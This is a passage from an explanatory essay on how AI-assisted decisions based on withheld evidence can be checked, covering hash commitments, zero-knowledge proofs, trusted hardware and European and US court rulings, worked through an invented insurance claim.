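At $\varepsilon = 1$ the software is right 73% of the time, so a handler who always follows it makes 73 correct decisions on average. She would make 70 by approving every refusal, so the noisy flag adds three, compared with 30 for a flag without noise. If $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.85, she does better by ignoring the flag. At $\varepsilon = 3$ she gets 95 right, but a person who was 50% sure of what the note contained can now become 95% sure. Her gain and the stranger's loss of privacy come from the same information, so no setting improves her decisions much without also reducing the stranger's privacy.

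Asking the same question repeatedly weakens the protection if the software draws new noise each time, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. A handler who asks five times at $\varepsilon = 1$ reduces the protection to that of a single answer at $\varepsilon = 5$. The software can avoid this by storing its first answer and repeating it.

Differential privacy adds little error when the question concerns many people. The number of errors in the cleared reader's random sample of 20 refusals already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about two. Adding standard noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ raises this to about two and a half. With a sample of 1,000, the noise would hardly matter. The technique therefore suits a regulator who wants to know how often the assistant is wrong, but it is poorly suited to deciding one man's claim, because it is designed to keep the result from revealing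 much about any single record.

### A hash tree over the eight items

A different approach keeps the closed items closed but prevents anyone from swapping their contents later. It uses a *commitment*, a short cryptographic value that fixes a record's content now so that someone can check it later. A commitment should be *hiding*, meaning it reveals nothing about the record, and *binding*, meaning nobody can feasibly find a second record that fits it.

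The usual tool is a hash function, written $H$, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. For the water-damage claim, the insurer numbers the items as follows.

| Position | Item | Open to the handler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim form | Yes |
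| 2 | Policy wording | Yes |
| 3 | Photographs | Yes |
| 4 | Repair estimate | Yes |
| 5 | Fraud-team note | No |
| 6 | Another customer's file | No |
| 7 | Vendor's risk score | No |
| 8 | Legal advice | No |

For each item $x_i$, the insurer picks a long random number $s_i$, called a *salt*, and computes the hash of the two together. It then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

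$$h_i = H(s_i \,\|\, x_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

$$\text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})$$

The sign $\|$ means that one string follows the other. The structure is a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree after its inventor, Ralph Merkle. The insurer gives the root to the handler, or preferably to someone outside the company, when the assistant makes its recommendation.

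Months later, the handler wants to check whether her four documents are the ones in the recorded set. She takes the documents and their salts, computes $h_1$ to $h_4$, and combines them into $h_{1234}$. The insurer gives her one more hash, $h_{5678}$, which covers all four closed items. She combines the two hashes and compares the result with the root. If they match, her documents are in the set. If somebody has altered the repair estimate since the decision, the insurer cannot practically find a value to give her in place of $h_{5678}$ that would make the result match the root.

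If the policyholder has only the photographs, he would need three hashes, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The number grows slowly with the size of the set, and for a million items he would need about 20.

The salts matter because some of the items are easy to guess. Suppose the insurer's lawyer wants to confirm that item 8 is the advice she wrote, for which she needs $h_7$, the hash of the vendor's risk score. If the score is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the insurer used no salt, she can hash all 101 possibilities to find the match. With a long random salt, she would have to guess the salt as well. Each item needs its own salt, because the lawyer has to receive the one for her advice and could otherwise use it to test guesses about the score. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the same precaution in a design for checking commercial AI services, where every entry in the hash tree includes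 its position, a salt and the complete value.

A matching root does not prove that the record was complete, because the insurer could have left out a ninth document or the assistant's instructions before building the tree. It also does not prove that the items are true. If the fraud note concerns the wrong man, the root will still match. Nor does a match establish that any of the eight items affected the recommendation.

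The main benefit is that someone with clearance who eventually opens the fraud note can compute its hash and confirm that it is the note the insurer recorded at the time, not a tidier version written after the policyholder complained. This works only if the insurer could not also replace the root, so a root stored only on the insurer's own server offers little protection.

### Recording which version the assistant read

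The Copilot logs described earlier can name a file without fixing its contents or version. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, present software that records both. It keeps every version of a document in a chain in which each link depends on the one before:

$$c_n = H(c_{n-1} \,\|\, d_n \,\|\, n \,\|\, a_n \,\|\, t_n)$$

Here $d_n$ is the hash of the new version's content, $a_n$ is the person who edited it and $t_n$ is the time of the edit. Changing an old version, its editor or its date breaks every later link. Whenever somebody publishes a document, the system stores a *checkpoint*, which lists the current version of every published document and its place in its chain. When an agent reads a document, the audit trace records the document, the version and the checkpoint.

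If a builder corrects the repair estimate on Tuesday, a reviewer can tell that the assistant read Monday's version and can retrieve that version. The system can also prevent people from approving their own documents for use by agents, though by default it approves new documents automatically.

A live service, such as the one that supplies the vendor's score, may give a different answer later, so ContextNest can keep a copy of what the agent received, for 30 days by default. It then deletes the copy and keeps only a hash, unless someone has marked the copy for keeping.

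The tests so far are small. In one, Sulpovar and colleagues added outdated versions of six documents to a collection and asked 30 questions whose old and current answers conflicted. A model that received documents selected by ContextNest's tags answered 29 correctly. With ordinary keyword search, it answered 28 correctly when the search included the old versions and 27 when it did not. Keyword search did slightly better with the outdated documents included, so the test is weak evidence that excluding them helped. In one case, though, the search returned an outdated standard and the model confidently repeated it. In an earlier run of ten questions without outdated versions, keyword search led to one more correct answer than ContextNest's tags.

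A second test has more bearing on inspection. Sulpovar and colleagues asked 50 questions 20 times each over 1,060 artificial documents to see whether the same documents came back. They measured the overlap between two sets of results as the number of documents in both divided by the number in either, so two searches that each return three documents and share two of them score 0.5. ContextNest's tags and keyword search returned the same documents every time. A common method of searching by meaning returned varying documents on 40 of the 50 questions, with an average overlap of 0.61 and a lowest average for any one question of 0.21.

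The researchers had set that search to look less thoroughly and had rebuilt its index in a new order after every five repetitions, so the 80% comes from a stress test and is not a typical rate. But even a lower rate would complicate the experiment of removing the fraud note and rerunning the assistant. If retrieval also returns different documents, a changed recommendation may not be due to the note. The tester would need to keep the other documents fixed.

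ContextNest's resistance to tampering follows from its design, but the experiment to test it was scheduled and had not yet been run. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access could change both the content and the hashes, which is another reason to keep a copy of the latest checkpoint elsewhere. They also treat confidentiality as out of scope. The chain formula contains no salt, so an insurer that showed outsiders the hash of a guessable item would have the same problem as with the risk score. The first author's company develops the software.

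### Proving something about a note that stays closed

The hash tree fixes the fraud note's contents without revealing them to the handler. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show her one chosen fact about them, because it lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For this claim, the most useful statement would be that item 5 in the recorded set contains a date of birth different from the one on the claim form. Both sides know the root and the claim form's date, while the insurer keeps the note, its salt and the stranger's date of birth private.

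The proof would go roughly like this:

1. A programmer writes the check as a long list of equations. Together they require that the note and salt give $h_5$, that $h_5$ leads up the tree to the root, and that the two dates differ.
2. The insurer's computer runs the check on the real note and commits to every intermediate value, with random masking to hide them.
3. Random challenges decide which combinations of those values the insurer must answer for. In practice a hash of everything committed so far usually supplies the challenges, which prevents the insurer from choosing easy ones.
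4. The handler's software checks the answers against the root and the date on the claim form.

An honest insurer can always produce a proof that passes if the dates differ, but the insurer has only a negligible chance of producing one if they are the same. The handler learns that the note has a different date of birth and could overturn the refusal on that basis, without seeing the stranger's details.

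Repeated random checks are effective because a cheating provider's chances of passing each one multiply. In Song's scheme, a provider that gets at least half of the computational work wrong has at most a one-half chance of passing each check. After 105 checks the chance is at most $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that tried $2^{64}$ times would succeed with a probability below $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. But with this setting the scheme also accepts a provider that skips just under half of the work. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth takes 691 checks in each of three groups and makes proving take 6.6 times as much work. Other systems can catch a single error because they first encode the computation so that one false value changes much of the record.

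The fraud note would need a date-of-birth field that software can read reliably. If the investigator wrote "in his fifties" in the middle of a paragraph, there would be no date for the equations to compare. An insurer that knows the dates differ might also not offer a proof, so a rule would have to require it to prove either that they differ or that they match.

Song points out that if hidden values affect whether a system can produce a proof, its failures reveal information about those values. Song adds that the size and timing of proofs must not depend on secrets either. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the proof for each part of a language model at about 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes whatever the model's dimensions, so the proof's size reveals nothing about those dimensions.

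### Proving that an explanation is genuine

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to explanations. Its example is a bank that refuses a loan and has an incentive to give the applicant an explanation he cannot contest. Because the bank keeps its model secret, it could make the decision with one model and base the explanation on another that looks more acceptable.

ExpProof makes the bank commit to a single model in advance. It explains decisions with LIME, a standard method that creates several hundred imaginary applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The largest weights in the formula become the explanation. If the bank chose the imaginary applicants, it could pick a group that hid discrimination, so the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the sum determines the group. The proof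 then confirms that the bank followed the method with the committed model.

With the standard method and small neural networks, the bank's server needed at most about a minute and a half to create a proof. The applicant's computer needed at most 0.12 seconds to check the proof, which was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite outcome took almost five minutes. These networks were far smaller than a language model, with two layers of 16 units and 14 to 23 input features.

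The proof reveals nothing about the model beyond what the decision and the explanation reveal, but it does not reduce what the explanation itself discloses. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could train its model to produce innocuous explanations for biased decisions. ExpProof would certify those explanations because the bank computed them as promised.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in proofs about a model's overall quality. They describe an insurer that wants to prove its claims model is accurate without revealing it. The insurer commits to the model, proves that it scores well on an auditor's test cases, and then proves for each customer that it used the same model. Even if the cryptography works perfectly, these proofs can be misleading, because an insurer that sees the test cases before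 committing can build a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model could be certified as more than 99% accurate yet score below 30% on new cases of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing on cases that the insurer could not have seen when it built the model.

Neither kind of proof shows how much the fraud note contributed. Economists usually divide credit using the *Shapley value*, which is the average change in the result when an item is added, taken over every possible order of adding the items. If either the fraud note or the vendor's score would be enough for a refusal, removing one changes nothing. The Shapley value gives each half the credit, because whichever is added first causes the refusal and each comes before the other in half the orders. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves such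 values for items in data marketplaces without revealing the underlying scores. Creating a proof takes seconds or minutes, and checking it takes seconds. The method covers classification, so somebody would have to adapt it before an insurer could apply it to documents in an assistant's context.

### What it costs to prove a language model's answer

Proving that a language model produced a particular recommendation from a particular context takes far more computation than proving the result of a date comparison, because the proof must cover billions of multiplications. The amount of computation required has been the main obstacle. The following measurements were made on different hardware and for proofs of somewhat different claims, so they indicate the scale of the computation but can't be used to rank the methods.

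| Source | What the proof covered | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Explanation from a small network | Up to 1.5 minutes | 0.12 seconds | 13 KB |
| Song | Response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters | 7.5 minutes | About 0.01 seconds | 8 MiB |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported about 73 seconds for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, on 32 processor threads with only four tokens of context. A context of 32 tokens took about 1.8 times as long.

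*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports the fastest of these results for a large model. On one graphics processor, it proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. For 16,384 tokens, it took 398 seconds. Proving the decision on an insurance claim with 15,000 tokens of context would therefore take between six and seven minutes, which would be practical for an insurer when a refusal is disputed.

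Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof also applies to a specific prompt, which the person checking it has to know, and in the handler's case that prompt would contain the fraud note. Solberg intends the current version for auditors and for models whose parameters are already public. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB and takes about 19 seconds to check.

Sable also requires the model to work entirely in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can differ from one machine to another. On a standard collection of text, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version would therefore not verify a recommendation from the original, so the insurer would have to make its decisions with the whole-number version.

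Other systems hide more. Solberg describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the parameters of a model that has about 400 billion and proves roughly 111 tokens per second on one processor. It handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks only the next token after that passage. Song's design leaves the provider's ordinary software unchanged and keeps instructions, intermediate reasoning and documents returned by tools hidden from the person checking. This design comes closest to what the handler needs, but it comes from a preprint by an independent researcher, and Song has not finished formally proving that the fast version in the table hides everything it should. The design also does not check whether the documents returned by tools are true.

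Checking only part of the computation takes much less time. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values with a hash tree in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along one path through the network. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds. But the revealed values include some of the model's own parameters, which a vendor may want to keep secret.

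### Protected hardware

An insurer can avoid most of this overhead by running the assistant on a chip designed to block access even by the machine's owner. The chip encrypts the program's memory, computes a hash of the loaded software, and signs the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. The signed statement is called an *attestation*. Anyone can compare the hash with that of software they have already examined. The fraud team could release the key to its encrypted note only after this check succeeds, so that only the approved program can read the note.

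Companies already have other reasons to want such systems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the approach as a way to protect its models and its users' data.

The attestation identifies the program, but the handler still has to trust the chip. Song explains that this means trusting the manufacturer's keys and internal software, and assuming that nobody can infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Relying on the chip also ties the insurer to particular processors. These risks may be reasonable for an ordinary insurance claim, but they would be harder to accept if the manufacturer, or a government able to pressure it, had a stake in the decision.

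An approved program can still contain a bad model or receive the wrong file. If the fraud team releases the note about the other man, the chip will protect his privacy, but the assistant will still use his record against the policyholder.

### A model that reads the file and reports a verdict

The remaining option is to let a second model read the restricted items and answer the handler's questions about them. For example, the handler could ask whether the fraud note concerns this policyholder, and the model would answer yes or no. Some courts use cleared human readers in a similar way, but a model could do this for every claim.

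The closest experiment is *Permit*, which tries to make one model give different answers to people with different permissions, even when the restricted text is in its input. The researchers compared the model's internal activity with and without an instruction describing the user's permissions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. Permit learns small adjustments along such directions and applies them while the model writes.

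The researchers tested Permit with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 16,000 documents from a medical system, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each role. Between 0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed something beyond the user's permission. Permit also scored over 18% better than the previous best method on a combined measure of how much permitted information the answers included and how accurate it was. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so an insurer that rents a model through another company's service could not normally use it.

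A leakage rate of 2.5% would mean one breach in every 40 answers, which is a lot for a busy claims department. The more important limitation is that Permit's test was about reporting facts the user was allowed to know. A model acting as a cleared reader has to judge a document that the handler cannot see and tell her the conclusion, which could be wrong even if the model leaks nothing.

An insurer could test that directly by planting fraud notes that it knows belong to the wrong person. If the model caught all 50 of 50 planted notes, the insurer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of such errors, provided the planted cases resemble the real ones. The insurer would also need to include notes about the right person, because a model that always reported a mismatch would catch all 50 too.

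Limiting the form of the answer limits the leakage too. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but several answers together can reveal much more. There are about 22,000 possible dates of birth in a 60-year range, so 15 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify one exactly. The system could allow the handler two or three fixed questions per claim and refuse the rest. A paragraph justifying the model's verdict could disclose far more, so someone would need to check it before the handler saw it.

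The handler now has to trust whoever chose the reader, wrote its instructions and gave it the file. Proofs or protected hardware could reduce her reliance on the insurer by confirming which model ran and which recorded items it ran on, but they cannot ensure that the model's judgement is sound. The documents can also contain instructions that the model follows, and Xu and colleagues list attacks that work this way through retrieved text. The reader should be a different model from the insurer's assistant, since a copy might repeat the confusion over the surname.

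## How courts and regulators handle reasons that cannot be shown

Courts were handling files that one side may not read long before anyone proposed having a second model inspect them. They often rely on a person to read the file, designated by a statute or a judge rather than by the party that owns it. How much the excluded side must still be told has been harder to settle. The most important European ruling so far on this question for automated decisions came from a dispute about a phone contract.

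### A contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her any more.

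In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the law. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, which did not explain how it had reached the result. The ruling became final, but CK received nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the company had already explained enough.

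CK sued again, and the Vienna court hearing this second case noticed a more serious problem. The company had given her information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

Invented numbers show why "equal weighting" explains so little. Suppose the company rates four facts about an applicant from 0 to 100 and takes the average, and the operator requires at least 65. She gets 90, 80 and 70 for three of the facts and 8 for her address:

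$$\frac{90 + 80 + 70 + 8}{4} = 62$$

The weights are equal, as the company said, but her address caused the refusal. She could not discover that from the weights. It would help her far more to know that a rating of 20 for her address would have been enough.

### What counts as an explanation

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should receive: the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check all this. The court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

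In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and the company cannot omit it because the process is complex.

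Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard. The Court reasoned that the explanation should enable people to use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to contest an automated decision and put forward their own view, which they cannot do properly without first understanding the reasons for it. Most people could not learn those reasons from a formula. For credit scores, the Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result.

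This is a sensible standard for contesting a refusal, but it does less to help people check whether the explanation is true. CK could receive a clear counterfactual and have no way of knowing whether it described the real calculation. The Court gave her some help with the mismatch she had already found. She can demand the credit profile the operator relied on, because a profile a company generates about someone is that person's data. The company must also explain how it obtained the real result and why that result differed from the one it showed her. Cryptographic proofs that tie an explanation to a particular model could make explanations easier to check, but the ruling does not require them.

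### When the company pleads secrecy

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country cannot decide the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy in advance. The interests have to be weighed in each case, including the protection of the company's trade secrets and other people's data, but the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information.

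A company that considers some of the information protected must send it to the data protection authority or the court. The judgment refers to "allegedly protected information", so the company's claim alone does not make the information protected. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The authority or court reads the material, weighs the interests, and decides how much the affected person may see. The authority's staff owe a duty of professional secrecy, so they can act as cleared readers without making the material public.

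The Vienna court had also asked what minimum information the affected person must receive if only the authority or court sees the protected material. Its proposed list included the input data, their influence on the score, and an explanation of why the person got that score. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list as a guaranteed minimum and left the authority or court to decide the extent of access in each case, so two authorities could let the affected person see different amounts of the same formula.

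When companies sue each other over the misuse of a trade secret, an EU directive lets judges restrict who sees the secret, but the people allowed to see it must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The ruling does not guarantee that CK or her lawyer will have similar access.

### The water-damage claim under the same rules

The policyholder first has to establish that this right to an explanation applies. Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but the claims handler approves each refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply if the handler approves whatever the assistant recommends. If she examines the claim properly and makes up her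 own mind, the policyholder may lose this particular right to an explanation, even though her examination doesn't reveal the fraud note to him.

If the right applies, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The policyholder asks the insurer for his data and for an explanation of the refusal. He doesn't need to know which closed items exist.
2. The insurer tells him which of his data the assistant used and how they led to the refusal. It might add that without a suspicion of earlier fraud, it would probably have paid.
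3. If the insurer believes that part of the answer contains trade secrets or other people's data, it sends that part to the data protection authority or the court.
4. An official or judge reads it, checks whether the claim of secrecy is justified, and weighs the policyholder's interests against those of the vendor or the other customer.
5. The authority or court decides whether he gets all of it, some of it or none, though a refusal of all information is not an acceptable outcome.
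6. The policyholder uses what he has received to contest the refusal, and can ask for a person to look at the decision.

The four closed items would probably fare differently. These are likely outcomes under the ruling, and no court has decided such a case.

| Closed item | Insurer's objection | What the policyholder might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud-team note | Another person's privacy and the investigation | The suspicion in outline, with the other man's identity removed |
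| Another customer's file | That customer's privacy | Perhaps only the fact that the assistant used another claim for comparison |
| Vendor's risk score | Trade secrecy | His score, the data behind it and their effect, without the formula |
| Legal advice | Legal privilege | Unclear, because the ruling concerned only trade secrets and other people's data |

A gist of the fraud note could include a year of birth, the detail that exposed most of the errors in the earlier invented example. The policyholder would see at once that the year wasn't his. An attentive official with both the claim form and the note might notice the mismatch even sooner. But the official's task at this stage is to decide how much to disclose, not whether the insurer should pay for the kitchen, so the official may never compare the two dates.

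### What happened next in Austria

Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that an explanation must address the individual's own case. Agencies that claim a trade secret may have to submit it to the authority, and those that fail to explain or cooperate risk a fine.

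The authority then applied the ruling to the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025) records that a customer applied for electricity and gas in October 2023 through a company acting for him. Within a minute, he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier handled up to 10,000 applications a month and argued that people couldn't check them all. The authority concluded from the supplier's statement and the timing that no human had checked this application.

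The supplier had referred the customer's questions about his rating to the agency, KSV1870, which stated in its privacy notice that only its business partners made the assessment. KSV1870 also argued that its exact calculation was a trade secret and that the customer was entitled only to the principle behind it. After the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the authority asked the agency whether it wanted to add anything. The agency replied that the cases were different and that it had explained enough.

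The authority disagreed and found that the agency's automatic calculation and transmission of the score had violated the customer's rights. It dismissed the same complaint against the supplier, but found that both companies had failed to explain the automated decision. It gave them four weeks to tell him:

- which of his personal data went into the score, and by what mathematical and statistical principles
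- how much each input mattered and how it influenced the result
- how the score could affect whether he gets, keeps or loses a contract

An average person must be able to understand the answer. The order goes further than the suggested counterfactual, because knowing the weight of every input would let the customer look for the one that seems wrong. The order also bans the agency from calculating such scores about the customer for use in automated decisions unless he consents.

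Before the order came, the customer had objected to his score, and the agency had checked it by hand and changed it to a better one. The supplier had offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, but by then he had signed a less favourable one elsewhere. The better score came too late to save him money, and he still had no proper explanation of the old one. Rulings like this establish what a company was obliged to provide, but they are poor evidence of whether an explanation helps, because the proceedings usually end before the person has received one and tried to use it.

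A later ruling narrowed the right. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, heard a case about a man's credit score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had held that the credit agency owed him an explanation, since a bad score could lead a shop to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. The higher court overturned that ruling in June 2026. It held that the right applies only to a concrete automated decision that significantly affects the person, and that the lower court had not established that one was made, only that somebody might have relied on the score. The court had taken the same view in earlier rulings, from December 2025 onwards.

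This is a defensible reading of the GDPR, but it disadvantages people who don't know whether anyone has made a decision about them. A shopper who sees fewer ways to pay may assume that the shop offers everyone the same options. The policyholder is better placed because he has a letter refusing his claim, though a court would still need to find out how much the assistant's recommendation influenced the refusal. The man in the mail-order case first asked for his data in April 2021, and more than five years later the courts had not finally settled whether the agency owed him an explanation.

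### Secret evidence and the essence of the grounds

A credit agency keeps its formula secret for commercial reasons. The argument for secrecy is stronger in national-security cases, where a leak could endanger lives, and courts hearing these cases have had to define the minimum that a person must be told.

The leading EU case is *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years and had a British wife and eight children. In 2006 the government refused to readmit him on security grounds. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a British court that can hear evidence in secret. The Commission dismissed his appeal in two judgments, one open and one closed. In the open judgment, it acknowledged that ZZ had seen little of the case against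 him and nothing on the critical issues, but it was satisfied that he was a threat "for reasons which are explained only in the closed judgment".

The Court of Appeal read both judgments and considered the reasoning easily sufficient. ZZ objected that he could not answer it. The Court of Justice agreed that this mattered, and distinguished between the *grounds* of a decision and the *evidence* for them. A state may withhold evidence if disclosure would, for example, endanger an informant or reveal how its agencies work. But it must always tell the person the essence of the grounds, because they can't use their right to be heard without knowing what to answer.

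The state must also prove that disclosure would harm security, as the judge may not presume it. If the judge finds that full disclosure would be safe and the state still refuses, the court must decide the case using only what the person has seen. If secrecy is justified, the judge must consider whether to give the evidence less weight because the person could not challenge it. When the case returned to London, the Court of Appeal held that confidentiality could affect how the authorities tell someone the essence of the grounds, but could not justify withholding that essence, according to WLR Daily's law-report summary, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014).

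In the insurance case, the essence of the grounds might be "we believe you made a fraudulent claim for a burst pipe in 2022", and the fraud note would be the evidence. A policyholder who had no insurance that year could prove it without seeing the note. A vaguer statement, such as "we have concerns about your claims history", would leave him guessing which claim the insurer meant. *ZZ* applies to EU citizens whom a state excludes on security grounds, so the policyholder couldn't rely on it against a private insurer, but its distinction between grounds and evidence would be useful in his case too.

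British courts had already reached a similar position on gists. In 2009 the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which could confine him to his home for much of the day, must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the lawyer representing him in the closed hearings. But in 2011 the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who was suing for discrimination after losing his security clearance had no automatic right to a gist. He faced less severe consequences than the loss of liberty.

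### An advocate who cannot ask questions

The lawyer in the closed hearings is a *special advocate*, a barrister with security clearance who represents the excluded person's interests but, unlike an ordinary lawyer, is not responsible to that person. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the rules that governed this arrangement in ZZ's case.

At first, the special advocate could talk freely with ZZ and his lawyers about the open evidence. The government then gave the advocate the closed material, including anything that helped ZZ's case, and its reasons for withholding it from ZZ. After that, the advocate needed the court's permission to discuss the case with ZZ. The two sides argued in private about how much of the material ZZ could see. Whenever the court upheld the government's objection to disclosure, it had to consider ordering a summary for ZZ. If the government refused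 to provide one, the court could stop it from relying on the material. The special advocate could then cross-examine the government's witnesses in the closed part of the appeal.

Special advocates have been among the strongest critics of this system. Most of them signed a joint response to a government consultation in December 2011 that called closed hearings inherently unfair. They objected above all that they could not take instructions once they had read the closed material. They could seek the court's permission to ask the person they represented a question, but they rarely did because the government would see the request and could oppose it. The rules also allowed them to call evidence, but they had almost no practical way to find any.

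How much this matters depends on the error. Suppose a special advocate reads the fraud note on the policyholder's behalf and finds another man's date of birth in it. The claim form gives the right date, so she can expose the mistake without asking him. Now suppose the note instead repeats a neighbour's false story that he flooded the kitchen on purpose. Only he could tell her that the neighbour has been fighting him over a fence for ten years, but she cannot ask about the neighbour and he doesn't know the dispute is relevant.

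The rules let ZZ write to his special advocates through his lawyers after the advocates had read the closed material, but without permission the advocates could only acknowledge the letter. An affected person can make the most of this by sending a lot of information, including old addresses, previous claims and people who hold a grudge. The gist and the cleared reader work better together than either does alone, because a person who has the gist knows which facts to send.

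### Who may examine the criteria

People had assembled the evidence against ZZ, but an airline passenger may attract suspicion because software has compared his booking with a set of criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union examined an EU directive that requires national units to screen passenger records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. When software flags a possible match, a person must review it before the unit passes it on. The Court considered that review essential because the automated step has a fairly substantial margin of error.

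The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined", so the Court concluded that the units could not use a self-learning system that changes its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of such technology might prevent anyone from understanding why a program had flagged a passenger, which could make the human review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. The prohibition depends on the directive's wording and does not extend to machine learning elsewhere, but the concern about opacity applies much more widely.

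The judgment also sets out who must be able to examine what.

| Who | What they must be able to examine or understand |
|---|---|
| The passenger, before any court case | How the criteria and programs work, though not necessarily the criteria themselves |
| The passenger, in court | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them, except where State security is at risk |
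| The court | All the same material |
| The unit's data protection officer | All the data processed, plus the criteria and databases |
| The national supervisory authority | The criteria and databases, if it chooses to investigate them |

Access increases as the dispute becomes more serious. At the first stage, the passenger needs to know only enough to decide whether to go to court. This is a good way to discourage people from gaming the system, because they don't automatically receive the criteria by asking, though they normally do if they sue. The drawback is that many people will never sue over a missed flight.

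The insurer's office has no equivalent of the table. If it did, the handler would correspond to the officer who reviews each match. The Court requires that officer to have clear criteria for checking whether the person really could be involved in a crime. A handler who isn't allowed to open the fraud note would struggle to do an equivalent check.

### The Houston teachers and their expert

People who can read the protected material may still be unable to verify the result, as a lawsuit by teachers in Houston, Texas, shows. The city's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and used the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated the software as a trade secret and would not reveal it even to the district.

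In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether this violated the teachers' constitutional right to fair procedure. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available to them. The teachers' expert, who got far more access to the underlying code during the lawsuit than any teacher had, could not reproduce the scores either. The judge therefore had good evidence that an ordinary teacher had no realistic chance of finding a mistake.

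Correcting an error would also have been difficult. Each teacher's score depended on results from across the district, so changing one teacher's data could mean rerunning the whole analysis and could alter other teachers' scores. The district had told teachers that a rerun would be expensive. A teacher who passed the first test of inspection by finding an error might therefore still fail the third.

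The judge allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial and rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. He did not order SAS to publish its code, reasoning that when a public body makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that people cannot check, the proper remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The case settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while they remained unverifiable.

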